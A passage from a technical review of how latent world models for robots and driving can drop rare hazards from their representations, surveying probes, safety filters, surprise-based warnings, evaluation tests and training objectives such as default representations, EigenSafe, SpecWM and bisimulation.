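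Extra weight can make the problem worse for a self-predictive model. In the earlier calculation for a random hazard that lasts one frame, recording the hazard adds εd² to the loss and reduces it by εD², where d is the jump in the latent and D is the size of the hazard's visible consequence. The table shows the net reduction in loss for ε = 0.001 and d = 1. A negative number means that the encoder has a lower loss if it drops the hazard.

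| Size of the consequence, D | No extra weight | All frame pairs with the hazard × 100 | Only pairs that start with the hazard × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 0.399 |
| 0.5 | −0.00075 | −0.075 | 0.024 |
| 0 | −0.001 | −0.1 | −0.001 |

If the hazard has a large visible consequence, any extra weight helps the encoder keep it. If the consequence is small, weighting every pair that includes the hazard pushes the encoder harder to drop it, because this also multiplies the weight of the hazard's unpredictable arrival by 100. Weighting only the pairs that start with the hazard avoids this problem. If the hazard has no visible consequence, neither scheme trains the encoder to keep it. Extra weight can improve the model's estimate of what follows a brief, unpredictable hazard, but it can't make the hazard last longer or give it a precursor.

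### Staging and generating hazards

When the training data contain no examples of a hazard, researchers have to add them. Qu and colleagues do this by staging failures in a driving simulator. Some of the drivers are partly trained agents that brake late or leave their lane. Others are experts whose actions a script overrides, for instance by holding the throttle when the expert would brake. The recording continues long enough to include the consequences of each mistake. To show how the mistake could be corrected, an expert policy labels every state with the action it would have taken and the state's value.

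How Qu and colleagues cut up the recordings also matters. The model learns from windows of 32 steps, 16 in the past and 16 in the future. If a crash ends the recording, it can appear only at the end of an ordinary window, so the model would never train on a crash one step away. They add windows that start at every step before the crash, so the crash appears at every distance from 1 to 16 steps.

In the CARLA driving simulator, their system completed 95 per cent of its routes on average, more than any method they compared it with. The staged failures are only one part of the system, which also penalises predicted collisions and keeps learning as it drives. It receives a bird's-eye map with separate layers for vehicles and pedestrians, so its encoder doesn't have to find a child in a camera image. The result is therefore evidence about supplying missing outcomes, but little evidence about whether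 an encoder would keep a small visual detail.

*Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) notes that purely synthetic simulators differ from real roads in important ways. Video generators produce more realistic crashes, but recent ones don't take the car's planned path as an input, according to the neutral world model paper. So their videos can show what a crash looks like but not whether braking would have prevented it.

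The neutral model takes the path as an input and can also draw other road users along specified paths. When researchers moved these paths sideways, vehicles in the video moved 0.96 times as far on average, and pedestrians moved 0.84 times as far. The model could therefore produce many variations on a recorded scene. But as Ma and colleagues note, being able to generate a scene does not make it credible. A generated crash happens because someone asked for it, so the video provides no evidence about how likely the crash is.

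A model may also have learned that a hazard is possible but rarely generate it. If an outcome has a 1 per cent probability, ten randomly generated videos will all miss it about 90 per cent of the time. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for such outcomes directly. Its video models turn random noise into predictions, and it adjusts the noise until a vision-language model classifies the video as showing a specified event, such as a spill or a collision. A penalty on noise unlike the model's normal input is meant to keep the video plausible. The share of bad outcomes detected rose from 54 to 94 per cent, and using these predictions to choose a robot's actions raised its success rate from 39 to 71 per cent.

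This search can't find an outcome that the model has never learned, but it could help diagnose Vista's errors. We can't tell from a single video per scene whether Vista gives collisions a low probability or almost none. If steering produced plausible collisions, better sampling might be enough. Otherwise, Vista would need new data.

### Varying only how often a hazard occurs

None of these studies varies only how often a hazard occurs while keeping its persistence and predictability fixed. The CIFAR-10 experiment comes closest, but photographs have no dynamics, and removing images reduced both the class's share of the data and its number of examples. The driving study added crashes to its training data at the same time as new roads, new cameras and a new loss function.

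A direct test in the two-room building would fix the probability of climbing out of the pit at 0.5 and vary the probability of falling in from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 per step. This changes the pit's share of visits about a hundredfold, while its persistence stays the same and its eigenvalue barely changes. One set of models would train on recordings of equal length, so rarer falls would give fewer examples of the pit. Another set would train on recordings long enough to contain the same number of falls. If probes failed to detect the pit only in the first set, the cause would be too few examples. If they failed in both, the pit's small share of the training loss would be enough to make the models discard it.

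## Would ordinary tests or a safety monitor reveal that a hazard is missing?

A rare hazard is about as rare in an ordinary test set as in the training data, so a model can discard it and still get a good average score. Suppose a hazard appears in one frame of 10,000. A probe that always predicts "safe" is 99.99 per cent accurate. If the model's prediction error is 100 times as large on hazard frames as on others, the mean error rises by only about 1 per cent. Retraining the same model with a different random seed can change the mean by more than that.

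Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's accuracy on hazard frames and its accuracy on safe frames. A probe that labels every frame "safe" therefore scores only 50 per cent. But balanced accuracy can still overstate how well a warning system works when hazards are rare. If one frame in 10,000 contained a hazard, a probe that was right on 99 per cent of both kinds of frame would raise about 100 false alarms for every hazard it detected.

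### Low error, high reward and poor forecasts

A planner compares many candidate action sequences, including ones that nobody recorded, and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the chosen plan's true cost exceeds the best plan's by at most twice the largest cost error among the candidates. The paper also shows that a model with no error on the recorded data can have an error of any size on the states that new actions reach.

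You et al. trained JEPAs with SIGReg on two simulated tasks. On PushT, a block-pushing task, three runs that differed only in random seed had validation losses of 0.0089, 0.0101 and 0.0103, but their success rates ranged from 78 to 92 per cent. Across all runs, success rate had a rank correlation of 0.024 with validation loss and 0.62 with a score that measured prediction quality on the states reached by the planner's candidates. The study had only 12 runs, covering two tasks, two training losses and three seeds, and choosing a model by the new score worked no better than choosing it by success rate.

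High reward doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts either. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, gave world models a recorded series of actions and compared the latents the models predicted with those the encoder produced from the real observations. The table shows this agreement, with 100 per cent being perfect, for a version of CartPole in which the agent must first swing the pole upright. TD-MPC2 is a world model trained partly on rewards.

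| Model and input | Agreement after 10 steps | After 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, physical state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, one image and true velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWorldModel, physical state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWorldModel, one image and true velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

The image-based TD-MPC2 earned almost as much reward as the version that received the physical state, although its 30-step forecasts were nearly useless. TD-MPC2 also learns a policy and a value function, which can choose good actions without good forecasts. When the researchers removed the policy and value function and planned with latent forecasts alone, reward fell sharply for image-based models on two of three tasks. In a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, the rank correlation between reward and 30-step agreement was −0.11, statistically indistinguishable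 from zero. An agent like this might avoid the hazards it met in training, but its forecasts would be a poor way to check a new plan.

To avoid a hazard, a planner also needs a model that correctly predicts how outcomes differ between actions. Min and colleagues tested this in a simulator by running 300 different action sequences from each of 256 starting states on each of four tasks. They split each model's prediction error into a part shared by all 300 sequences and a part that varied between them. The shared part was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, however, correcting only the varying part improved the ranking of actions more than correcting only the shared part. In a separate test of LeWorldModel, correcting the shared part helped more on two tasks. A driving model could therefore have a low average error because it predicts the road and buildings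 well, but still mispredict the effect of braking.

### What a probe can and can't show

A successful probe shows that the latents contain a quantity in a form the probe can decode. A failed probe is weaker evidence that the quantity is missing, because the probe may be too simple or trained on too few examples. Pendharkar's near-chance results for a random cue were convincing partly because the same kind of probe decoded the cue perfectly from other encoders.

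A model can predict or plan poorly even when a probe recovers the state perfectly from its latents. In a simulation of two connected rooms, Maes and colleagues found that probes located the agent as accurately from LeWorldModel's latents as from those of PLDM, an older JEPA, but LeWorldModel planned less successfully. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider planned with a perfect simulator and then added noise to its predictions. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, but reward fell as the predictions got worse.

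Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, test more directly whether a network uses a quantity. They trained a network to predict a pendulum's next state, and a linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy almost perfectly from its internal features. They then replaced the part of those features that the probe reads with the same part from a different state. If the network used the energy, its output should have followed the swapped value, but the correlation between the two was −0.01. When they trained a new output on the same frozen features to predict how far the pendulum would swing, the correlation was 0.97. The network did not need the energy for its original task, because position and velocity already determine the next state. But a driving model could similarly encode a pedestrian without using that information in its output.

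In another experiment, Liao and Cao trained 12 models on a task with a misleading shortcut. Probes recovered the relevant quantity perfectly from all 12. When the shortcut stopped working, the six models that relied on it fell to an accuracy of 0.14, while the other six scored 1.00. The swap test had already separated the two groups. But the test can miss a quantity that a network does use, because the network may store several copies of it and the test replaces only one.

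### Safety filters and hazards the camera can't see

A latent safety filter checks the action a robot is about to take and replaces it if the predicted outcome is too dangerous. It adds a classifier to the world model, which gives each latent z a safety margin ℓ(z) that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. One common design learns a safety value,

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)},

where z′ is the next latent and the maximum is over the robot's actions. V is the smallest margin the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. The filter takes over when the value falls below a threshold.

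*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies two ways such a filter can fail. In an estimation gap, the latent doesn't contain enough information to tell whether the robot is in danger now. In a prediction gap, a failure can be detected from the latent once it has happened, but there is too little warning beforehand.

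In an experiment designed to create an estimation gap, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The arm's normal policy was to leave the pan there, so only the filter could stop the wax from passing 72°C. One world model learned from colour images, and another from colour and infrared images. In 20 trials each, the filter with infrared lifted the pan every time, while the colour-only filter left it on the hotplate 17 times.

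In the prediction-gap experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera can record spilled rice but not what is inside the bottle. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model assigned a failure probability below 20 per cent to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once.

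To find out whether tests on recorded data would have revealed these gaps, the researchers trained a linear probe to classify the current state as safe or unsafe. The last column of the table shows the estimated fraction of uncertainty about this label that the encoded observation removes. A probe that gives every frame the same probability scores zero or less.

| Task and sensor | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Uncertainty removed |
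|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour camera | 87.0% | 62.6% | 22.1% |
| Wax, infrared camera | 96.9% | 98.3% | 80.1% |
| Rice, colour camera | 99.4% | 98.8% | 96.2% |
| Rice, touch sensor | 83.8% | 68.7% | 22.1% |

For the wax, an accuracy of 87 per cent could seem decent, but the other two measures show that the colour images reveal little about temperature. For the rice, the scores on all three measures are excellent because they test only whether rice has already spilled.

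The prediction gap was also barely visible in forecasts of the next 16 steps. The colour-only model classified 98.2 per cent of rice outcomes correctly, compared with 98.5 per cent for the model with touch. Most of the test cases were probably easy, with the rice already on the plate or the bottle nowhere near spilling. The difference became clear only in the cases where the models disagreed. The model with touch was right in about 75 per cent of those.

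Kim and colleagues tried a different remedy for each gap. For the wax, they trained a world model to reconstruct both colour and infrared images from colour images alone. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but its timing was poor because the colour images still contained little information about the temperature. It stepped in at an average infrared brightness of 0.52 (standard deviation 0.21), compared with a danger threshold of 0.75. The filter that received infrared images stepped in at 0.70 on average, with much less variation. The extra training apparently helped the model predict that lifting the pan reduces the danger, but not how close the danger was.

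For the rice, they left the world model unchanged and made the filter more cautious. They recorded the predicted failure probabilities in 50 real spills and chose a threshold that should let through about 12 per cent of spills. This method, conformal calibration, set the threshold at 0.02 for the colour-only filter and 0.24 for the filter with touch. They then ran each filter 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one.

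| Filter | Poured from the full bottle | Poured from the empty bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

After calibration, the two filters were equally safe with a full bottle, but only because the colour-only filter blocked almost every pour. Calibration also requires recorded failures that resemble future ones. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most α without blocking every action takes at least 1/α − 1 recorded failures, or 999 for a miss rate of one in 1,000. Collecting that many is feasible when a failure means spilled rice, but not when it means an injured pedestrian.

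### Warnings from prediction errors

A filter can also become more cautious when the world model's recent predictions have been wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, measure the distance between each predicted latent and the latent the encoder infers from the new observation. They use recent distances to set the radius of a ball around the next prediction, and the filter acts on the lowest safety value it can find inside that ball.

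The first test used a simulated car that entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Two existing kinds of warning signal barely reacted. The first, disagreement among several predictors, stayed low because they all made similar wrong predictions. The second checked whether the safety values were consistent with one another, and they were, because the filter had learned them all from the same faulty model. The car crashed with the filters that used these signals, while the new filter steered it away from the obstacle.

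The researchers then tested a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Across 480 runs, they replayed recorded throws and checked whether each filter intervened. When the camera images arrived late, the new filter rescued about twice as many failing throws as the best alternative. The method guarantees a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the ball's radius, but not on how often the robot fails. The filter also reacts only after a prediction has gone wrong, which may be too late for a child one step from the car.

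This method can also fail when the encoder has dropped the hazard. If neither the predicted latent nor the inferred one encodes the child, the two can agree closely, and the filter then won't become more cautious.

The same limit applies to surprise, a signal based on the gap between prediction and observation. Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel's surprise in three simulated environments by changing an object's colour or moving objects to random places midway through an episode. The sudden moves raised surprise significantly in all three environments, but the colour changes did not. Surprise may be good enough for noticing impossible motion, but it could miss a change only in colour, such as a traffic light turning red. For DINO-WM, a world model built on a general-purpose image encoder, neither change raised surprise significantly in the environment with a robot arm and a cube. Surprise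 is also the wrong signal for a hazard that the model predicts correctly, such as a fall into a marked hole.

Even when a hazard causes surprise, the agent may mistake it for a sensor fault. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues treat surprise as a sign of a faulty sensor. With several sensors, their agent looks for the combination of inputs that causes the least surprise. With one sensor, it can reject an image that the model reconstructs unusually badly and rely on its own predictions instead. This helped simulated cars cope with glare, jitter and other image corruption. The experiments didn't include rare hazards, but if only one camera can see a child, the agent might reject that camera's image as faulty.

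### What no latent monitor can recover

Like a controller, a monitor that reads only the latent cannot distinguish two situations with exactly the same history of latents and actions, even if only one has a child in the road. If it raises the alarm with probability q in both, it misses the child with probability 1 − q and gives a false alarm with probability q when there is no child. These error rates add up to 100 per cent, so changing the threshold can lower one only by raising the other.

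The colour-only rice filter came close to this limit. It let the robot pour from 14 per cent of full bottles and refused 82 per cent of empty ones, and these two rates add up to 96 per cent. With the touch sensor, the sum fell to 54 per cent.

Nearly identical latents cause a milder version of the problem. In the two-room building, keeping two patterns left a gap of 0.04 between the pit and the right room. If the latent has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, a threshold halfway between them misses 2.3 per cent of pit states and wrongly flags 2.3 per cent of right-room states. Since the agent is in the right room about 500 times as often as in the pit, the monitor raises about 12 false alarms for each correct alarm.

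A monitor can do better if it has another source of information. If the hazard is visible in the image but missing from the latent, a separate detector could read the camera directly. If the image doesn't show the hazard either, as with the full bottle, the robot needs another sensor. An earlier observation can also help if its latent kept information about the hazard.

### A test for a missing hazard

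A useful test would check the encoder, predictor and planner separately, using hazards the tester creates deliberately. For a driving model, this could be a simulated child stepping into the road.

A **balanced probe** is trained and tested on equal numbers of frames with a child in the road, a child on the kerb and no child. Without the kerb frames, a probe that only detects children would pass. All frames from one event should go in the same set, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The results should report misses and false alarms separately, and include comparable probes on the original images and on an untrained encoder. If a probe can find the child in the images but even a strong one can't find the child in the latents, the encoder has probably lost the information.

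An evaluation should report prediction error separately for each kind of frame and for each number of steps before the child enters the road. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider similarly mapped errors in velocity across CartPole's possible states and found larger errors at high speeds. Each quantity also needs its own score. In the robot-arm environment, a nonlinear probe of LeWorldModel's latents gave a correlation of 0.999 for the cube's position but only 0.164 for its rotation about the vertical axis.

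In a **matched-pair test**, an evaluator renders the same street with and without the child, changing nothing else. The evaluator compares the distance between the two latents with the distance caused by adding a harmless object of the same size, such as a litter bin on the pavement, then predicts forward from both latents with the same actions to see whether the difference lasts. A swap test can show whether the predicted danger changes when only the part of the latent that encodes the child changes.

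The tester should also restore the simulator to one state with the child present, then simulate both braking and continuing to drive. The tester can then use the model to rank the two actions, first by its predicted outcomes and then by the encoded real outcomes. If only the second ranking is right, the predictor is at fault. In Min and colleagues' tests of LeWorldModel on PushT, ranking by the encoded real outcomes instead of the predicted ones raised the rank correlation with the true results from 0.193 to 0.631. In the robot-arm environment, neither ranking was informative, which suggests a problem in the encoder or in how the planner measures distance from the goal.

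**Trials that start near the hazard.** This test runs the complete system from states a few steps before the child enters the road. If the system completes 300 independent trials without a collision, the collision rate from such states is below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The same number of trials without the child would reveal a system that passes by stopping every time. Each starting state also needs a trial with a planner that uses the true simulator. If that planner also hits the child, the car was probably already too close to stop.

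## Which training objectives keep hazard-relevant features, and what do they give up?

If a test shows that a driving model's latents don't encode a child in the road, more training with the same objective may not help, because the objective may favour discarding that information. Earlier sections covered reward labels, extra weight on hazard frames and inverse dynamics. Other remedies change the matrix that supplies the eigenvectors, the target that the latents have to match, or the statistics of the future that the agent stores. Most of these other remedies require someone to define harm in advance, and the rest give no special protection to hazard-relevant features.

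### Putting rewards into the matrix

The matrices in the earlier spectral methods contain only transitions, so they take no account of how large a penalty is. Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, study an alternative from neuroscience called the default representation:

Z = [diag(exp(−r/κ)) − P]⁻¹.

Here r lists the rewards, which must be negative in every state that doesn't end the episode. P is the transition matrix under a default policy, such as moving at random, and κ sets the agent's penalty for departing from that policy.

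The successor representation, (I − γP)⁻¹, has almost the same form as the default representation, since it equals [I/γ − P]⁻¹ divided by γ. The default representation therefore in effect gives each state its own discount, exp(r/κ). With κ = 1.3, the value in one of the paper's main experiments, a state with a reward of −1 has a discount of 0.46, while a state with a reward of −20 has a discount of about 0.0000002, so routes through the second state contribute almost nothing to the representation.

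In the two-room building, suppose each step in a room has a reward of −1 and each step in the pit has a reward of −20. The leading eigenvector of Z is then 1 in the left room, 0.95 in the right room and 0.0000001 in the pit. If the pit's reward is −2 instead, the pit's entry is 0.16. If all three rewards are −1, the eigenvector is 1 everywhere, which agrees with the paper's theorem that equal rewards give the same eigenvectors as the successor representation.

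The pit's entry depends on its penalty and hardly at all on how often the agent falls in, but the warning in the right room weakens as falls become rarer. If falls were ten times rarer, the right room's entry would rise from 0.95 to 0.995.

*Shaping Proto-Value Functions via Rewards* put rewards into the transition matrix a decade earlier by making moves to high-reward neighbours more likely. This works for barriers, and the method recovered the original eigenvectors of a three-room building after its walls were replaced with negative rewards. But it would not work for a single pit whose only neighbour is the edge cell, because the move out of the pit still leads to the edge with probability 1. The leading eigenvectors would still have nearly equal entries for the two cells, as ordinary proto-value functions do. The default representation avoids this by attaching the penalty to the pit itself.

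Tse and colleagues compared the default and successor representations in four small grid worlds. The agent received a reward of −1 for each step and −20 for stepping on certain tiles, which lay on the shortest route to the goal. It received an extra reward for moving to states with higher entries in the representation's leading eigenvector. The successor representation led agents along the shortest route, across the penalized tiles. Over 50 runs, agents guided by the default representation earned significantly more reward than those guided by the successor representation.

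The default representation gives up some exploration to avoid hazards. When its eigenvectors guided exploration, the agent stayed away from low-reward tiles but visited slightly fewer states because it had to take detours. But in RiverSwim, a standard exploration problem, an agent with an exploration bonus based on the default representation earned a total reward of 2.96 million, compared with 1.21 million using the successor representation.

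A more serious drawback is that the default representation can be reused only when the reward changes are confined to terminal states, whereas successor features can evaluate a policy after any reward change. If a new pit appears in the middle of a room, the agent has to relearn the default representation.

Large penalties also cause numerical overflow. With κ = 1.3, a penalty of 1,000 puts a number of about 10³³⁴ in the matrix, but standard 64-bit arithmetic can only represent numbers up to about 10³⁰⁸. A larger κ avoids the overflow but penalizes the agent more for departing from its default policy. The experiments use a table with an entry for every pair of states, so they don't show whether a neural network could learn the same eigenvectors from camera images.

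### An eigenvector that measures survival

Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, build a matrix specifically for safety. They delete the failure states from the transition matrix, so the probabilities in each row add up to the chance of surviving the next step. Multiplying by this matrix t times gives the probability of surviving t steps. For large t, this probability is approximately

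c × v(x) × λᵗ,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue, v is its eigenvector, x is the starting state and c is a constant. The eigenvalue describes how safe the policy is overall, and v(x) compares the long-run chance of survival from different starting states.

If the pit counts as a failure, deleting it from the two-room building's transition matrix leaves the rows (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.989). The largest eigenvalue of this smaller matrix is 0.9995, so the chance of survival halves about every 1,400 steps. Its eigenvector is 1 in the left room and 0.95 in the right room, so an agent starting in the right room is about 5 per cent less likely to survive in the long run than one starting in the left. The default representation gave the same two numbers with a penalty of 20, because a penalty that large has almost the same effect as a failure the agent never recovers from.

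The matrix no longer contains the failure, so it doesn't matter how long the failure lasts or whether the simulator resets afterwards, as it did in the earlier rankings. The designer also needs only one eigenvector, so there is no list from which truncation could drop hazards.

In practice, a neural network learns a version of v that scores each action as well as each state. It is trained so that, for every recorded transition, λ times the current score equals the score one step later. If the transition leads to failure, the target is zero. An action that always leads into the pit should therefore score zero, even if the recorded policy rarely takes it. A second loss term keeps the largest score close to 1, because otherwise the network could output zero everywhere.

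Jang and colleagues tested EigenSafe on four simulated tasks, such as making a four-legged robot run without dropping a ball from a plate on its back. They compared it with an agent that ignores safety and with two existing safety methods. On every task, EigenSafe achieved a better balance between reward and time without failure over four training seeds.

They also used it on a real robot arm that had to pick up a bowl of almonds and pour them into a pan without spilling any or hitting anything. The training data contained 150 successful demonstrations and 203 failures. At each step, a policy trained to imitate the demonstrations proposed 50 actions, and the robot took the one with the tenth-highest safety score. In 20 trials, the filtered policy was safer and more successful than both the unfiltered policy and a policy trained only on the successes. In one recorded failure of the unfiltered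 policy, the score fell when the robot gripped the bowl poorly, well before the almonds spilled.

Choosing the highest-scoring action worked less well. Jang and colleagues attribute this to unreliable scores for unusual actions, which have too few examples in the data.

The robot experiment shows that a spectral method can warn of a hazard, but not that it can recover information about a hazard that the encoder has dropped. The network received the camera images as DINOv2 features, so if those features had omitted the almonds, the safety score could not have recovered them. Failures were also not rare, making up 58 per cent of the demonstrations.

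The eigenvector also loses information about how serious each failure is, so a spilled almond counts as much as an injured person. The theory assumes that the agent can get from any safe state to any other. If a building has two unconnected wings, and the chance of surviving each step is at most 0.999 in one and 0.99 in the other, the leading eigenvector is zero throughout the more dangerous wing and can't show which parts of it are safer.

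### Choosing which observations should look alike

Another option is to specify directly which observations should have similar latents. *World Modeling Through Spectral Alignment* (Molin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this with a world model called SpecWM. It converts a distance d between two frames into a target similarity, exp(−d/b), where b sets the range over which distances matter. Training adjusts the encoder so that the dot products of its latents match these targets, while a predictor learns to predict the next latent as usual.

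The function that assigns the similarities is called a kernel. If it assigns one to every pair of frames, the best latents come from the leading eigenvectors of the table of similarities. SpecWM is therefore still a spectral method, but the designer chooses the similarities in the table.

The simplest kernel needs no labels, because d is just the number of steps between two frames of the same recording. On three simulated robot-arm benchmarks, this temporal kernel substantially improved planning over LeWorldModel.

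| Benchmark | LeWorldModel | SpecWM, temporal kernel |
|---|---|---|
| OGBench Cube | 52% | 68% |
| OGBench Scene | 49% | 77% |
| CALVIN | 29% | 51% |

Each figure is an average over three training seeds and three points late in training, with 100 planning tasks per benchmark. The planner scores actions higher when their predicted result is more similar to the goal, and the temporal kernel makes that similarity reflect how many steps away the goal is. The kernel may also make the encoder less sensitive to static scenery. The similarity loss compares frames only within a recording and subtracts their average, so a background that never changes can't help the encoder match the targets.

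The choice of kernel strongly affected what the latents contained. The table shows the fraction of variance that a linear probe recovered on OGBench Scene, where 1 is perfect. The state kernel compares the simulator's complete physical state, the depth kernel compares depth images, and the robot kernel compares only the robot's measurements of its body.

| Quantity | Temporal | State | Depth | Robot |
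|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Arm | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Drawer | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.01 |
| Window | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Buttons | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

With the robot kernel, the encoder kept the arm and lost almost everything else. With the depth kernel, it kept the drawer and the window but lost the cube and the buttons, probably because this kernel adds up differences over all pixels, and the cube and buttons change few of them. The encoder would lose a distant pedestrian for the same reason.

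The temporal kernel handles hazards poorly for a different reason. If b is ten steps, any two successive frames have a target similarity of 0.90, even if the robot fell off a ledge between them. Molin and colleagues also tested a kernel that adds learned estimates of the fewest steps needed to get from one state to another and back. If falling takes one step and climbing back takes 1,000, the distance is 1,001 and the target similarity is practically zero. This kernel should therefore separate an irreversible fall from the ledge above it, provided the estimates are accurate. Its planning results were about as good as the temporal kernel's, but the probe recovered only 0.51 of the variance in the cube's position.

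### What a kernel for hazards might look like

A designer could label each frame h = 1 if a hazard is present and h = 0 if not, then add a term to the kernel that makes frames with the same h more similar. Molin and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a linear probe can perfectly recover the labels from which a kernel is built. None of their five kernels was for hazards.

Rarity would make such a kernel harder to learn. In a batch of n frames, the hazard term (the product of two frames' h values after subtracting the mean) has an eigenvalue of nε(1 − ε), where ε is the hazard's share of the frames. With ε = 0.001, this is about 250 times smaller than the matching eigenvalue for a feature present in half the frames. Because the loss is a squared error, omitting the hazard would increase it about 63,000 times less than omitting the common feature.

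SpecWM partly corrects this when its kernel covers all pairs, because it replaces each eigenvalue with its square root before training. This reduces the ratio from 63,000 to about 250. The designer could remove the remaining imbalance by giving the hazard term more weight. If training reached the exact minimum, a latent with enough dimensions would contain the hazard anyway, but imperfect training can easily miss a term that contributes so little to the loss.

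A better choice for h might be the probability of a crash in the near future. It would vary in many more frames, such as those on an icy stretch of road, and it would distinguish dangerous situations from safe ones before a crash. EigenSafe's survival score could provide a similar number, but learning it would first require collecting failures.

### Making the latent record named objects

*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network, called an auxiliary head, trained to recover the positions and sizes of chosen objects from the latent. The head's error also trains the encoder, so omitting one of these objects raises the loss even if the object doesn't help predict the next latent. The designer can remove the head after training, so it need not slow the model down in use.

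In this title, "spectral" refers to sines and cosines of the objects' coordinates, not to eigenvectors of the dynamics. They let the head handle identical objects, which have no natural order to list them in. Summing the positions would remove the order but lose too much information, because balls at 0.2 and 0.8 have the same total as two balls at 0.5. Summing cos(2πx) instead gives 0.62 for the first pair and −2 for the second, so the head can tell them apart. Using several frequencies makes accidental matches unlikely.

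The main test uses a ball that the agent controls and one or more balls that bounce on their own. LeWorldModel's latents encoded almost nothing about the controlled ball's position. The table shows planning success over four steps and the correlation between distances in the latent space and differences in the balls' positions.

| Other balls | Model | Success | Correlation, controlled ball | Correlation, other balls |
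|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LeWorldModel | 1.1% | −0.010 | 0.423 |
| 1 | With head | 92.4% | 0.431 | 0.325 |
| 3 | LeWorldModel | 2.7% | −0.004 | 0.417 |
| 3 | With head | 81.2% | 0.405 | 0.336 |
| 6 | LeWorldModel | 1.9% | 0.017 | 0.004 |
| 6 | With head | 67.2% | 0.380 | 0.275 |

Planning improves greatly, but this doesn't show that the agent avoids hazards better. The hazards here are the bouncing balls, which the agent is supposed to avoid touching on its way to the target. However, a trial counts as a success if the controlled ball ends within one pixel of the target, even if it hits something on the way. With one or three bouncing balls, the head also weakened the correlation for those balls, even though it had to recover their positions too. Using more of the latent for one named object can leave less room for another.

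On four ordinary planning tasks, adding the head raised success by 2 to 4.8 percentage points, so it doesn't seem to harm general performance. Zhu and colleagues took the positions from the simulators. On real roads, an object detector could supply them, but the head would then be trained on the detector's mistakes. For example, if the detector missed a child, the training target would leave the child out.

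The head's loss still competes with the prediction loss. If a child appears at random in 0.1 per cent of frames, the head's loss for omitting the child is also averaged over all frames, while keeping the child makes the next latent harder to predict. The designer may need to give more weight to the frames with the child or to the head's loss. Unlike extra weight on the prediction loss alone, either change can help even if the child has no visible effect on the next frame.

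### What bisimulation can merge

The methods above add information to the latent. Bisimulation instead removes differences that don't matter, such as a change of wallpaper, which could free space for a hazard. It treats two states as equivalent if they give the same rewards and lead to equivalent futures. The distance between states x and y is

d(x, y) = |r(x) − r(y)| + γW(x, y),

where r is the expected reward and W measures how far apart the two distributions of next states are, using the same distance d.

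The reward term could keep a rare hazard distinct from other states. If each step in the pit carries a penalty of 100, the pit is at least 100 away from the right room, however rarely the agent falls in. Only about 0.2 per cent of random pairs of states in training contain the pit and a room, but the squared error for merging such a pair is at least 10,000, so merging these pairs adds about 20 to the average loss. Merging two common states that differ in reward by 1 adds at most about 0.5.

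Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) leave out the reward term in *JEPA-Bisim*. They add a bisimulation encoder to frozen features from a vision model, with the aim of making the model ignore background changes. They argue that futures alone are enough to determine which states are equivalent, and that a JEPA should be able to learn without task-specific rewards. In tests on a maze and a block-pushing task, planning became more robust to new backgrounds and moving distractions, with latents up to ten times smaller than those of DINO-WM, the model they started from.

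But without rewards, nothing in the equation keeps states apart. Let D be the largest distance between any two states. W can't be larger than D, so D can be at most γD, and since γ is below 1, D must be zero. Every state is then equivalent to every other. Toso and colleagues prevent this collapse with a penalty that keeps the latents spread out. Which states remain distinct therefore depends on that penalty and on the prediction loss, neither of which includes a measure of harm.

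A world model is most likely to merge states that differ in harm but not in motion. For example, a robot moves across contaminated floor just as it moves across clean floor. Training a model to keep only differences in movement does not push it to separate the two, even if the contaminated patch is common, lasts for years and fills the camera's view. The model is less likely to merge a pit with safe floor, because the robot moves differently once it falls in.

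### Storing the spread of outcomes

Ordinary successor features store only averages, which can hide a small chance of disaster. Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, also store a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the feature totals vary from one run to another and how they vary together. If w lists the reward for each feature and ψ the expected totals, the agent scores an action by

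ψᵀw + (β/2)wᵀΣw.

The first term is the expected return, and the second is the variance of that return multiplied by β/2. A negative β makes the agent avoid variable returns. The agent can use the formula as soon as it receives a new set of rewards, as with ordinary successor features.

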